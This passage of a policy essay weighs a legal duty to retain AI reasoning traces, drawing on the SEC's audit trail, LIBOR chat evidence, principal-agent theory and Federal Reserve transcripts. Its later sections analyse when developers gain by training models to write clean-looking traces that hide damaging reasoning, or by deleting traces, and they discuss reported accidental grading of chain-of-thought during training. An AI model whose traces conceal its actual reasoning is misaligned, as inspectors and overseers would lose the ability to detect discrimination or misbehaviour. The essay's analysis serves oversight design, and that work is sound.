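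Cato would have the SEC go to a judge and demand the records it needs for a specific investigation. That works well once an investigator has a suspect, but not for catching somebody like Stevenson, who spread orders over several brokers, because an agency can't ask for the records of a person it hasn't noticed. The strongest argument for a searchable central database is therefore that investigators can use it to find suspects. The announcements that use the word "uncover" support this argument if the SEC chose the word carefully. Without that advantage, requiring each firm to keep its own records and produce them on request would achieve most of the same results for less money.

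### A growing bill and a shrinking archive

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would cost $55.8 million a year to run. The operators' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. They cut it to about $228 million in May 2025 and $188 million in November, and approved about $156 million for 2026, still nearly three times the estimate. These figures cover only the central system. In April 2026 the SEC was still asking brokers what they spent on reporting to the CAT.

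The main reason for the overrun was volume. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Cloud fees for storage and processing were less than a dollar per million events, but they still totaled $135 million. Much of the growth was in options quotes, the prices that dealers post and constantly revise. The median daily number of quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Automated systems can generate far more records than human traders could, and AI agents might do the same.

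The SEC has responded by reducing the data the CAT holds, starting with personal data. In 2020 it dropped the requirement to collect social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers, and in February 2025 it dropped the requirement to collect the names, addresses and birth years of individual Americans. The January 2026 order made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and let the operators delete any of this data they already held.

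Privacy was the main motive. Cato cites a March 2025 report by the SEC's inspector general, which found that 28 people had access that did not match their authorisation and that on four occasions users had extracted more data than permitted. The American Securities Association, a trade group, calls the CAT a "honeypot" for hackers. Better Markets responds that the SEC could have added encryption and other protections, an option the agency acknowledged but rejected as potentially costly to the industry.

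Investigators now generally get customers' names through blue-sheet requests, which firms have ten business days to answer. That delay is tolerable in a case that takes years. Losing addresses may matter more when a trader uses other people's accounts, since a shared address is an obvious way to connect the accounts.

The shorter storage period is harder to defend. The CAT's original plan required six years of searchable data. In September 2025 the SEC allowed deletion after five years, and in March 2026 it reduced that to three. *The CAT's New Diet*, a summary by the law firm Katten, puts the savings from this and the other storage cuts at $23.5 million to $32 million a year, the largest item in the package.

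The SEC has acknowledged that regulators need to analyse trading more than three years old because the government generally has five years to bring a securities fraud case. Benjamin Schiffrin of Better Markets quotes this acknowledgement in FTF News' *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System*, and says he could hardly imagine "a more shameful change". The SEC argues that the package as a whole balances savings against the system's usefulness to regulators.

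The evidence an investigator loses depends on the offence. Brokers' six-year trade lists should preserve evidence of insider trading. But brokers only have to keep order memoranda for three years, so a spoofer's cancelled orders could disappear from the CAT and the broker's files at about the same time. Exchanges must generally keep their records for five years, so they would still have some of the evidence, but staff would again have to collect and match it by hand. In consumer lending, too, lenders can delete records before the deadline for bringing a claim. A retention duty for AI records should last at least as long as somebody can bring a claim, and the CAT shows that legislators would also have to prevent later cost-cutting from shortening it.

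The SEC nevertheless wants to keep the system. In an August 2026 letter covered in Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool*, the agency's chairman, Paul Atkins, raised the idea of scrapping the CAT in its current form and putting the SEC in direct charge. The formal proposal followed on 20 November. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control*, reports that it aims to cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million. Congress would pay for the system instead of the exchanges and brokers. Legis1 reports that FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe and the trading firm Citadel had all supported this arrangement.

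The proposal is modest evidence that the CAT is useful, because the SEC still wants substantially the same information even though it would have to justify the expense to Congress every year. In April the SEC had openly asked whether it needed the CAT at all, and Atkins had complained that the system's costs had "ballooned beyond belief". The SEC's support would be weaker evidence if other people were paying, since an agency will naturally favour data that others pay for.

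### What traders wrote to each other

Trading data could not have settled the LIBOR scandal. LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate that banks set each day by estimating what they would have to pay to borrow from one another. Payments on a vast number of loans and derivatives depended on it. A bank could always defend its estimate as an honest judgement.

Emails and chat messages removed that defence. In them, traders asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to move them up or down to suit the traders' positions. Investigators could compare a request with the rate the bank submitted that day. When Barclays settled with British and American authorities in June 2012, for about $450 million, the regulators published some of these exchanges. In one, a trader outside the bank thanked a contact there with "Dude. I owe you big time!" and promised a bottle of Bollinger.

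The foreign-exchange cases followed the same course. Traders at rival banks shared information about their customers' orders in chat rooms, one of which they called "The Cartel", before each day's benchmark rates were set. In November 2014, regulators in Britain, the United States and Switzerland imposed penalties of about $4.3 billion on six banks. The following May, Citicorp, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and the Royal Bank of Scotland pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to manipulate the price of dollars and euros.

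These are the best examples in finance of retained text revealing intent, and supporters of a retention duty for reasoning traces are right to cite them. In the messages, the people who wanted something done gave the reason in their own words. They had to be clear, because a colleague could not help without knowing which way to move the rate.

Prosecutions of individuals were less successful. In October 2018 a New York jury acquitted three former members of the Cartel chat room. The prosecutors had years of their messages, but the defence argued that the men had swapped information without agreeing to fix prices. In January 2022 a US appeals court overturned the LIBOR convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders, Matthew Connolly and Gavin Black. The messages showed that traders had tried to influence the bank's estimates, but the court held that prosecutors had not proved the estimates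 false, since the bank might have been able to borrow at those rates.

The UK Supreme Court quashed two more convictions in July 2025, those of Tom Hayes, formerly of UBS and Citigroup, and Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays. The trial judges had in effect told the juries that an estimate influenced by a bank's trading interests could not be genuine, when that was for the jury to decide. The court added that a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes on ample evidence. So the messages remained strong evidence of what the traders wanted, but they could not establish what the rules required or whether a particular estimate was dishonest.

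Regulators would face the same difficulty with reasoning traces. If a lending agent wrote that an applicant's religion made default more likely, a regulator would still need to show that religion had affected the decision. In the LIBOR cases, investigators could interview the people who wrote the messages, and some cooperated. Asking a model what it meant would only produce more text that might not reflect how it made the decision, so a regulator would have to rerun the application instead.

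### When lending records cleared the lender

Records can also show that an accusation is wrong. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar experience. New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card and decided who got credit.

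The department obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 applicants in New York and tested statistically whether women did worse than men with similar finances. It also reviewed the bank's policies and asked the bank to explain individual decisions that had drawn complaints. In March 2021 it reported that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Spouses who shared their money could still have very different credit histories, for instance when one of them was only an authorised user on the other's cards.

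The investigation's result depended on having the inputs and outcomes for all applicants. Hansson's complaint looked damning by itself, but explaining that one decision could not have shown how the bank treated women in general. The investigators did not need a record of step-by-step reasoning, although the bank had to be able to say which factors drove each decision.

The finding is limited because comparing people with similar credit scores misses any unfairness in the scores themselves, and the department said the wider credit scoring system deserved attention. It also criticised how the bank had treated its customers. People who asked why they had received a low limit often could not get a clear answer, and some reasonably suspected unfair treatment.

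## Theory: when a duty to keep records produces honest records

The traders in the LIBOR cases wrote to get something from a colleague, and most of them don't seem to have been thinking about investigators. An AI developer under a retention duty would know from the start that somebody might read its model's traces, and it controls the training that shapes how the model writes them. Economists have studied people in a similar position since the 1970s, usually using employees and managers as examples. In the economists' models, whether observation helps depends on what the observer sees and can do with it.

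### The case for watching

The simplest theory favours more records. An employer cannot see an employee's effort and pays according to results, which depend partly on luck. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, worked out when a further, imperfect piece of information makes a better contract possible. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains that the information helps if and only if it reveals something about what the employee did that the result did not. Even very noisy information can help. The lecture uses burglary insurance as an example of information that doesn't help. If precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes, the size of the loss reveals nothing about the precautions, so the customer should pay a fixed deductible whatever the loss.

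By this test, a reasoning trace is worth keeping alongside an event log if it reveals anything about how carefully the developer built the model that the log does not. A trace that is often unfaithful could pass, but one that the developer has trained to read well in all circumstances would fail, because it would look the same whether the developer had been careful or careless.

People also respond to observation when no contract ties their pay to results. In Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), a manager's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody knows the talent, including the manager, and employers set next year's wage by estimating it from past output. The manager therefore works hard to raise output and look more talented. Employers know how much effort to expect and subtract it, but a manager who worked less than expected would look less talented, so managers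 keep working hard, which Holmström compares to a rat race.

Better observation strengthens the motive. Employers weigh a new result by its precision (the inverse of its variance) relative to the precision of what they already believe. An extra dollar of output raises next year's wage by 50 cents if the two are equally precise, and by 75 cents if the result is three times as precise as their existing beliefs. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu 2018) corrected some errors in Holmström's mathematics but left the results qualitatively the same.

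In theory, people prepare and behave better when someone is observing them. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017), which tests such theories on the transcripts of a central bank committee, calls this the discipline effect. It should be strongest for newcomers, because observers know least about them. A developer that expected inspection might therefore test its models more thoroughly, especially new ones with no track record.

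Developers could face the same rat race over clean traces. If inspectors expect every developer to tidy its traces, a developer that leaves them rough will look worse than its rivals, even though everyone knows about the tidying. In Holmström's model, employers can subtract the effort they expect and recover an estimate of talent, but an inspector can't restore a sentence that the model never wrote.

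### When the observer sees the decision itself

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, asked when an employer does better by not watching an employee. The paper's example is abstract, but it fits an adviser who must tell a client whether a company is a fraud. In this version, half of companies are frauds and half of advisers are good. A good adviser always recognises a fraud but can only guess about an honest company. A bad adviser guesses every time. Neither the adviser nor the client knows whether the adviser is good.

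If the client learns only whether the advice proved right, the adviser's reputation depends on being right, so the adviser gives an honest opinion. That opinion is correct five times in eight.

Now the client also sees the advice and expects it to be honest. If an adviser says "fraud" and is right, the client's belief that the adviser is good rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the adviser says "fraud" and the company is honest, the belief stays at 1/2. If the adviser says "honest", the belief stays at 1/2 when that is right and drops to zero when it is wrong, because a good adviser never misses a fraud. Saying "fraud" is therefore never worse for the adviser's reputation and sometimes better, whatever the adviser privately thinks, so honest advice can't be sustained. The best remaining outcome for the client is that every adviser gives the same answer, which is right half the time, and the client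 learns nothing about which advisers are good.

The conformity effect is people's tendency to say safer and more uniform things because someone is observing them. It depends on people not knowing how able they are. Hansen and colleagues explain that people who do know may instead exaggerate to appear confident.

Prat's result supports secrecy only under certain conditions. If good advisers could also identify honest companies at least three-quarters of the time, advisers would stay honest even when the client could see their advice, and seeing it would help the client identify the good advisers. Only the fear of being proved wrong deters advisers from conforming, so the client can safely see more of the advice when the client learns more reliably how things turned out. Prat infers that decisions should not become public before their results, and notes that Sweden releases working papers only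 after the government has implemented a decision.

Prat's evidence from outside the model is thinner. The US Supreme Court argued similarly in 1974 that people who expect publication may "temper candor with a concern for appearances", but that is a judge's intuition. Prat also cites a finding that US pension funds, whose managers explain their strategies to professional overseers, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at returns. The difference could have many other causes.

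An AI model has no career to protect, so any conformity would have to come from how the developer trains it. A developer who wanted traces to resemble a competent loan officer's reasoning might train away the hesitations an inspector most needs to see, such as the lending agent's guess about income. Prat's model suggests that regulators should examine traces once they can see outcomes, and should test the outcomes separately, as New York's investigators did with the Apple Card. A tidy trace gives a developer little protection if statistics show that its model discriminates.

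Regulators may also find it hard to leave an archive closed. In the model, the client always gains by looking once the adviser has acted, and the promise not to look is most valuable when looking would reveal the most. A law that relied on a sealed archive would therefore have to bind the regulator in advance.

### When only part of the job is measurable

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed price and divide it however the owner asks. If the owner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all their effort into speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable.

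A fine for damaging wording would work like that bonus, because an inspector can check wording far more easily than discrimination.

Holmström's lecture describes a version in which the employee can manipulate the measure. The employee's score is the sum of real work and manipulation, but only real work benefits the employer. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of real work is worth $1 and that each activity costs the employee, in dollars, half the square of the amount done. If the employer pays $1 a point, the employee does one unit of each, which produces $1 of value for $1 of effort and leaves no net gain. At 50 cents a point, the employee does half a unit of each, which produces 50 cents of value for 25 cents of effort. No other rate yields a larger net gain, so the employer should keep the incentive weak.

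Holmström's real-world examples include the Atlanta public schools, where an investigation found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools and blamed 178 teachers and principals for correcting pupils' answers. At Wells Fargo, managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and cost it $185 million in penalties.

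The conclusion changes if the measured and unmeasured parts of a job support each other. Holmström and Milgrom find that rewarding teachers for teaching basic skills makes more sense when doing so also makes harder skills easier to teach. Likewise, a fine for mentioning an applicant's religion could improve an AI model's decisions only if the easiest way to keep religion out of the trace were to stop the model from using it. Training the model not to mention religion is probably easier in most cases, because software can check for a word automatically.

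### From a legal duty to a clean trace

The worry about clean-looking traces rests on a causal chain that combines these arguments. The duty creates legal exposure, which gives the developer a motive to make traces look clean. The developer acts on that motive in training, and the training pressure changes the trace. Any of these steps could fail.

A duty to keep traces creates risk for a developer only if somebody may read them and act on them. The law can reduce that risk by penalizing harmful conduct rather than wording, but a damaging trace will still be evidence. Suppose the penalty for unlawful discrimination is $400 million, and a frank trace raises the chance of proving it from 25% to 75%. Once an inquiry begins, the trace adds $200 million to the developer's expected penalty, even though no law forbids its wording. Penalizing conduct still matters, because developers can then avoid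 liability by fixing a model that discriminates, and they have much less to fear from an awkward phrase if it doesn't.

The exposure gives the developer a motive only if the developer bears the cost. In the loan case, a penalty would fall first on the lender, which can't retrain the model. But lenders could demand compensation from the developer in their contracts, or choose models whose traces cause them less trouble.

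The developer also has a reason to leave its traces alone, since they help it find faults. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading traces for misbehaviour may be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the ability to monitor traces an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

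The motive becomes training pressure only if the developer lets traces affect rewards or chooses between versions of a model by how their traces read. A company policy can forbid this, and outside inspectors can check compliance by examining the code that calculates rewards and the data it receives. They could not check compliance from the traces alone, because a trace shaped by training may look just like an honest trace from a well-behaved model.

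Laboratory experiments are needed to test whether the pressure changes the trace. In theory, the trace should have some protection on hard tasks, because the model needs to write out its steps to do them.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer faces a 1% chance each year of an inquiry in which a damaging trace would add $200 million to the penalty, an expected cost of $2 million a year. Shaping the traces, meaning training the model to avoid damaging wording, costs $1 million a year and eliminates that risk, so it saves the developer an expected $1 million a year.

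Now suppose a regulator audits the training, catches shaping 30% of the time, and fines the developer $50 million when it does. The expected fine is $15 million, so the developer can expect to lose $14 million by shaping. Far weaker audits would be enough. At a detection rate of 2%, the expected fine is $1 million and the developer breaks even, so any higher rate makes shaping unprofitable.

Honest traces can have the same effect when the developer uses them itself. If they are worth $3 million a year to the developer for finding faults, and shaping destroys that value, the developer makes a net loss of $2 million by shaping them, even without audits.

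In general, a developer gains from shaping its traces when *qL* > *c* + *v* + *dF*. Here *q* is the chance of an inquiry, *L* the extra penalty for a damaging trace, *c* the cost of shaping, *v* the value of honest traces to the developer, *d* the chance that an audit catches shaping, and *F* the fine for shaping.

| Case ($ million a year) | Exposure avoided | Cost of shaping | Value of honest traces lost | Expected fine | Net gain from shaping |
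|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Audits catch 30% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 15 | −14 |
| Audits catch 2% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No audits, honest traces useful | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| The same, with a 5% chance of an inquiry | 10 | 1 | 3 | 0 | +6 |

The bottom row shows a problem for supporters of a duty, because developers gain more from shaping traces when regulators use them more often in inquiries. With useful traces and no audits, shaping benefits the developer once the chance of an inquiry passes 2% a year. At 5%, audits would have to catch at least 12% of shaping to prevent it. A regulator that often uses traces in inquiries therefore needs to inspect training as well.

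The $3 million may also be a weak safeguard, because a developer could read honest traces throughout testing and shape the wording just before release, keeping most of the traces' value. But shaping is unlikely to work perfectly. If it removed only half the exposure, the gain would be $1 million, which just covers the cost.

### Deleting the file or owning up

Deleting a trace is cheaper for the developer than shaping it. The developer can read the trace first, so it keeps the $3 million and also avoids the $2 million exposure. If regulators notice a missing file only when they open an inquiry, the penalty for the gap has the same 1% chance of applying as the penalty for a damaging trace. To deter deletion, it must therefore be at least as large, $200 million. A $10 million fine would cost the developer an expected $100,000, far less than the $2 million exposure it avoids. The smaller fine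 would be enough if regulators checked archives routinely and found at least 20% of gaps. A court could also presume that a missing trace was damaging.

A more lenient approach is to lower the penalty for developers that report their own violations. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) model a person who has done harm and faces a penalty *s* with probability *p*. The person can instead confess and pay a certain penalty *r*, and will do so if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*. If the authority sets *r* equal to *p* × *s*, breaking the law costs the offender as much on average as before, so the deterrent is just as strong. The authority saves money because it no longer has to investigate the people who confess.

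In the invented example, this requires a discount of at least 99%. A developer with a 1% chance of paying an extra $200 million will confess only if confessing costs no more than $2 million. Halving the penalty would produce no confessions. If inspectors overlooked half of the violations they examined, that maximum would fall to $1 million. Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often modest even when the chance of punishment is well below 100%.

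Shaping makes leniency harder still, because a developer that can remove its exposure for $1 million won't plan to confess if the penalty for confessing is higher than that. With the 30% audits, shaping costs an expected $16 million and is no longer attractive, so the limit on that penalty returns to $2 million.

Much enforcement theory ignored what offenders spend to avoid being caught. *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties* argues that some of the theory's recommendations depend on assuming that offenders spend nothing. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, includes this spending and finds that leniency has another advantage, because people who report themselves don't pay for avoidance. A developer that reported itself would also leave its traces honest. But Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators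 Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, finds that when offenders differ in how likely they are to be caught, the best scheme does not induce all of them to confess. The developers most skilled at hiding violations would probably stay silent.

### Shaping that nobody chose

The example assumes that developers shape traces on purpose, but they have also done it by accident. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly graded traces during some of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough grading pressure would reduce monitorability.

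Anthropic has reported similar errors. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a technical fault that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The fault went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Changing legal exposure would not have prevented these mistakes, because they had no legal motive. The mistakes also suggest that a 30% detection rate may be optimistic, since Anthropic's own staff, with full access, missed the fault for so long. Self-reporting is limited for a related reason, which is that some violators, as Kaplow and Shavell note, don't know they have broken a rule. A firm may, for example, be unaware that it uses a regulated chemical.

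A fine that applied regardless of intent would give developers a reason to look for errors. Suppose that, without better checks, a developer accidentally grades traces one year in five. With the same audits and the same $50 million fine, these accidents would cost it an expected $3 million a year, so it should be willing to spend up to that much to prevent them. But once it found an error, staying silent would cost an expected $15 million, and it would confess only if confessing cost no more than that.

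Public disclosure let outsiders check OpenAI's reassurances about its accidental grading of models' reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that the company's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. A heavy fine for every admitted error could discourage such disclosures. Waiving the fine for accidents would protect these disclosures, but it would also tempt developers to describe deliberate shaping of reasoning traces as accidental. Inspectors would need records of the training itself to tell the difference.

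## How people behaved when their deliberations and messages had to be kept

In theory, people who expect an audience will prepare more carefully but also say safer things, and theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the part of the US Federal Reserve that sets interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that staff had been keeping transcripts of their meetings for years, and that the public would eventually read them. The evidence from banks is less clear. Many bankers whose firms had to archive business messages sent them from private phones instead, and US regulators have since changed their minds about how much that mattered.

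### The transcripts in the archive

The FOMC has 19 members: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks. From the 1970s staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes. Before reusing the tapes, staff typed up a nearly verbatim transcript and filed a copy. Members knew that staff reused the tapes and believed that no record survived. Most learned of the transcripts on a conference call on 15 October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting, and members could safely assume that it would do the same with new ones.

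Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, warned Congress that publishing the record would turn it into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers can test that warning because the archive shows how the same people talked before and after they knew the record would be published.

Hansen and colleagues compared the speech of the 19 members in office at the time of the discovery over the four years before and after it. They analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the state of the economy, which they had usually spent weeks studying. In the second, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the others responded, with less chance to prepare. The researchers used software to count each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that often occur together, to estimate how much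 of each member's speech went to each of 40 subjects.

The economy also changed during those eight years, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. The researchers therefore also compared newcomers, who should react most to an audience, with veterans at the same meetings. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at a meeting equally, such as a recession. In the table, the newcomer columns show how the gap between a member and a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed changed after 1993. All percentages are relative to the average before the discovery.

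| Measure | All members, economy | All members, policy | Newcomers against veterans, economy | Newcomers against veterans, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% (weak evidence) | +30% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Statements | No clear change | −16% | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29% | No clear change | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |
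| Time on data topics | No clear change | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |
| Predicted chance of not dissenting | Not measured | No clear change | Not measured | +3.5% |

Greenspan was partly right. In the policy discussion, members asked each other fewer questions and spoke at greater length but less often, averaging about five statements per meeting instead of about six. Staff lightly edited the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interjections, which could account for some of this drop. But editing is unlikely to explain why newcomers cut back so much more than veterans.

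In the economic discussion, newcomers quoted more figures, spent more time on data and raised subjects that their colleagues were not covering. Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign that newcomers prepared more, which is the discipline effect. In the policy discussion, the same people spoke up less and kept to a narrower range of subjects, which fits the conformity effect.

The evidence that newcomers agreed more with Greenspan is weaker than the evidence that they spoke up less. The 3.5% in the table amounts to about three percentage points, and it is a prediction from the subjects members talked about, not a count of actual disagreements. When the researchers used 70 topics instead of 40, the effect was about the same size but no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans in a set of disagreements that a researcher had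 coded by hand.

Some of the evidence that newcomers prepared more is also weak. To check the result, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990, when nothing had happened. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by 47% relative to veterans, almost exactly as much as after the real change. That estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant, and the researchers attribute it to noise. The time newcomers spent on data topics did not rise in this check, so it is probably better evidence of preparation.

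### Where the disagreement went

Other researchers have looked directly for open disagreement. Meade (2005) compared members' official votes with what they had said in the discussion beforehand, and found that they disagreed aloud more often than they voted against the chairman. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) used such data to test whether publication made members more reluctant to dissent. They found that members were less likely to challenge Greenspan's proposal aloud after 1993, even after allowing for economic conditions. Because the Fed had always published votes, Meade and Stasavage expected the release of transcripts to have no effect on voting, and in their statistical model it had none.

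The raw counts fit this explanation less well. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) compared 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992 with 32 from 1994 to 1997. Among voting members, spoken dissents fell from 48 to 27 and dissenting votes from 35 to 13. Governors changed most, with spoken dissents falling from 17 to 5 and dissenting votes from 16 to 2.

Votes were public throughout, so something other than the transcripts must have caused much of the fall in dissenting votes, and it may also have reduced spoken disagreement. A change in membership is a more plausible cause than easier decisions, because several governors left during these years and their replacements may have been more moderate. The decisions are unlikely to have become easier. Swank and colleagues point out that the Fed changed its main interest rate ten times in the later period, compared with five in the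 earlier one, and that seven of the later changes were increases, some of which annoyed the White House.

Swank and colleagues suggest that the real debate moved to unrecorded meetings. In their theory, competent experts tend to reach the same view, so a committee that argues in public looks less competent, and its members therefore settle their differences beforehand. Greenspan had predicted this. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before an FOMC meeting. Greenspan later replaced these visits by sharing his views at the governors' own meeting the day before, where Meyer found "a much truer give-and-take". The regional presidents did not attend that meeting, which might explain why dissents fell most among governors. But Meyer arrived after the transcripts became public, so his recollections can't show that their publication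 led to the private discussions.

Calomiris (2020) counts 208 dissenting votes by Federal Reserve governors between 1957 and 2013, only four of them after 1993. Calomiris believes that members negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. But publishing transcripts can't be the only reason dissents became rare, because two governors, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller, voted against the majority in July 2025, when the Fed was still publishing transcripts with a five-year delay. The chairman's authority and the committee's habits probably mattered at least as much.

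### Whether the debate got worse

Less disagreement does not necessarily mean worse reasoning. Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, examined every transcript from 1978 to 2007 and counted the sentences containing words or phrases that people use when they give reasons. The share rose from 14.3% before the move to publish transcripts to 18.6% after it. But the rise had begun when Greenspan became chairman in 1987, and publication had no significant effect either way once they controlled for the chairman and other conditions. Members used fewer contractions at first, a sign of more formal speech, but most of that change soon faded.

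This result is only partly reassuring, because a word list can detect the form of an argument but not whether the speaker is being candid. A member reading out a prepared statement may use "because" and "therefore" more often than one who is thinking aloud. Similarly, a reasoning trace may be orderly without being candid.

Hansen and colleagues tried to measure whether newcomers' remarks had become more useful, assuming that informative remarks influence what colleagues talk about later. Relative to veterans, the subjects that newcomers raised in the economic discussion matched the committee's later policy discussion 2% to 7% more closely after 1993, depending on the method. Newcomers' policy remarks also became better predictors of what the committee, and Greenspan in particular, discussed at the next meeting. The researchers conclude that the discipline effect was probably stronger than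 the conformity effect, though they do not claim that interest rate decisions improved.

The link to the next meeting has another possible explanation. Newcomers' policy remarks had become more like everyone else's, and a committee's concerns change slowly, so their remarks would resemble the next meeting's even if nobody had listened to them. The result within a single meeting is harder to explain this way, because newcomers' economic reports had become less like their colleagues', yet the later discussion moved closer to the newcomers' reports. The effect is still small, and it measures shared subjects, not whether anyone learned anything.

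In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) studied 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 and also estimated whether members gave better advice. Under secrecy, governors recommended a rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the chairman's about 29% of the time. After 1993, disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points among governors but only about 4 among presidents.

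The researchers then built a mathematical model of the committee in which the right policy is to raise rates in a boom and lower them in a recession. They estimate that publication improved members' advice overall, making it more likely to be right in recessions but less likely to be right in booms. Their main explanation is that members with a standing preference for high or low rates suppressed it to look competent and unbiased. Some of the lost disagreement may therefore have been harmful bias.

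That conclusion depends heavily on the model, which has to infer from members' own recommendations whether the economy was in a boom or a recession. It also leaves out extra preparation, on the grounds that the Fed's staff does much of the research anyway. So although Iaryczower and colleagues and Hansen and colleagues both favour publication on balance, their reasons differ. They also disagree about who cares most about reputation. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that governors do, while Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they left out every governor except Greenspan.

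The Fed studies give good evidence that publication made meetings more scripted, and fair evidence that newcomers prepared more and took less part in the policy debate. Whether the committee made better decisions remains uncertain, but nobody has shown that publication did serious damage.

### Messages on private phones

Bankers could avoid the record more simply by messaging on private phones than by holding a meeting before the meeting. Brokers meet their duty to keep business messages by archiving approved email and chat systems, and a text or WhatsApp message on a private phone usually bypasses that archive. Regulators call such messages off-channel communications.

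The SEC began a campaign against business messages on personal devices in December 2021 with a $125 million penalty against JPMorgan's brokerage arm. Employees there, including managers responsible for enforcing the rules, had discussed business on such devices for years. Since the SEC's 2022 financial year began in October 2021, the campaign has produced 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties.

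The SEC at first reasoned that missing messages deprive investigators of evidence. JPMorgan's brokerage arm had received subpoenas and document requests in many other investigations during the period, and it often failed to search employees' phones. It admitted that its failures had delayed SEC staff's access to evidence and sometimes made that evidence permanently unavailable. The complaint is serious because the LIBOR and foreign-exchange cases depended on messages of this kind. But the SEC's public orders generally did not identify a particular fraud that went unpunished because a message was missing.

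The SEC's present leadership now points out that the 95 cases identified no direct harm to investors, and regards the campaign as a poor use of the agency's resources. That is a fair argument about priorities, since $2.3 billion is a lot to collect for paperwork offences if fraud cases are waiting. It is a much weaker argument against keeping messages. A missing message rarely costs an investor money by itself. The harm comes when the message would have revealed a fraud, and nobody can tell whether it would have once it is gone.

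The fines prove that employees at many firms, including senior employees, did business on channels that their firms did not archive, which left a large gap in the record. The fines do not show how much conversation moved to those channels because of the rule.

The totals reflect how the SEC ran the campaign. Almost half of the money, about $1.1 billion, came from settlements announced on a single day in September 2022. Eight large banking groups paid $125 million each that day, so the penalties probably didn't track how many messages their employees had sent. The number of cases also depended on where the SEC looked and which firms came forward. In September 2024 it imposed no penalty on Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that had reported itself.

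We also can't tell from the fines why people used their phones. Some employees may have wanted to hide from the compliance department. Others were probably answering a client who preferred WhatsApp, or working from home during the pandemic. The record-keeping rule caused only the messages meant to avoid compliance, since people would have sent the others anyway. To estimate the rule's effect, researchers would need to compare similar employees with and without an archive, or follow the same people as a firm introduced one, and the SEC's cases don't allow either comparison.

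Some of the displaced talk also leaves no evidence, and in that respect the fines understate the displacement. Investigators can recover a WhatsApp message from either person's phone, but they usually cannot recover an unrecorded conversation over lunch. Still, the duty to keep messages did not silence everyone. Many traders wrote remarkably frank messages on systems that they knew their banks archived.

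### From committee members to models

FOMC members who worried about the transcripts had to censor themselves at each meeting, and veterans mostly did so less than newcomers. A developer can instead retrain the model that writes the traces. Every copy of the new version would then write differently, with no group that changes less, as the veterans did. The conformity effect in AI could therefore be much larger than it was at the Fed, and it could happen all at once.

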